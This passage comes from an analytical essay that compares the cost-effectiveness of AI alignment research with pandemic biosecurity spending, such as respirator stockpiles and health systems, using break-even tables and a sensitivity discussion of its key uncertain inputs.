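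Preventing such pandemics also saves money. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If such a pandemic has a 1% annual chance, the expected cost is $160 billion a year. The health-system programme costs $2.5 billion a year, so it would pay for itself through savings in the United States alone if it prevented one in 64 such pandemics. Even so, governments have often neglected such systems. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that in 2014 only a third of countries said their health arrangements met international standards.

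Alignment research also has everyday benefits, since companies can sell AI systems that reliably do what customers ask. Counting everyday benefits only for biosecurity would bias the comparison in its favour.

### Where the ranking flips

The respirator stock comes closer to matching alignment research than the health systems do, because it costs less and could achieve a higher r. The next table assumes that the stock works equally well against AI and human attackers, and that all the danger from AI falls within the stock's 20 years. It includes a fifth of the survey's 2% risk from people, or 0.4%, and leaves out natural pandemics, which would add less than one basis point. Spending the same $80 billion on alignment research would amount to about 4.8 doublings of the field's $3 billion. The last column shows the share of AI risk that each doubling must remove for alignment research to match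 the respirators.

| b | r | Basis points removed by respirators | Cost per basis point | Break-even share per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 4.5 | $18 billion | 0.09% |
| 5% | 10% | 9 | $8.9 billion | 0.19% |
| 50% | 10% | 54 | $1.5 billion | 1.2% |
| 5% | 50% | 45 | $1.8 billion | 0.96% |
| 50% | 50% | 270 | $300 million | 6.4% |

All of these break-even values except the first fall within Denkenberger and colleagues' range of 0.1% to 10%. At their average of 3%, alignment research is more cost-effective in every row except the last. At 0.1%, respirators are more cost-effective in every row except the first, where the two are nearly equal. An r of 50% is hard to justify for respirators alone, because Andrew Snyder-Beattie's team suggested that figure for their whole four-part plan.

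Once pandemics caused by people are included, the ranking also depends on p, because a lower p reduces the whole benefit of alignment research but only part of the benefit of respirators. In the fourth row, where b is 5% and r is 50%, if each doubling removes 3% of AI risk, respirators become the better purchase when p falls below about 1.8%, a range that includes Jones's baseline risk of 1%.

The risk from people has the opposite effect. If that risk is 0.01%, as the superforecasters estimate, the break-even share in the fourth row falls from 0.96% to 0.53%. The share also falls to 0.53% if the danger from AI is spread evenly over a century, because one stock of respirators then covers only a fifth of that danger.

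The two most important inputs, b and the share of AI risk that doubling alignment research removes, are also the hardest to estimate. The only published range for that share spans a factor of 100, as do the values of b in these examples. The next most important inputs are r and the size of the risk from people relative to the risk from AI. The cost of the biosecurity programme is the easiest of these inputs to estimate, but it matters less because $80 billion and $250 billion differ by a factor of only about three.

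Returns also diminish. Assuming each doubling has the same effect, the first $3 billion added to alignment research would reduce risk at $3 billion per basis point, even if a doubling removed only 0.1% of the risk. That is cheaper than respirators in the first two rows, although respirators are cheaper in the second row if the whole $80 billion is spent. A fair comparison at the smaller scale would also consider a smaller purchase of respirators, such as $10 billion for the world's essential workers.

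When estimates are very uncertain, the one for the top-ranked option also tends to be too optimistic, because errors that make an option look better make it more likely to rank first. Rethink Priorities allows for imprecision by treating two causes as competitive unless one is at least ten times as cost-effective as the other. If each doubling removes 3% of the risk, $80 billion of alignment research costs about $590 million per basis point, and it is at least ten times as cost-effective as respirators only in the first two rows of the respirator table. If each doubling removes 0.1%, the research costs about $17 billion per basis point, and respirators are at least ten times as cost-effective only in the third and fifth rows. In the other six comparisons, the two are competitive.
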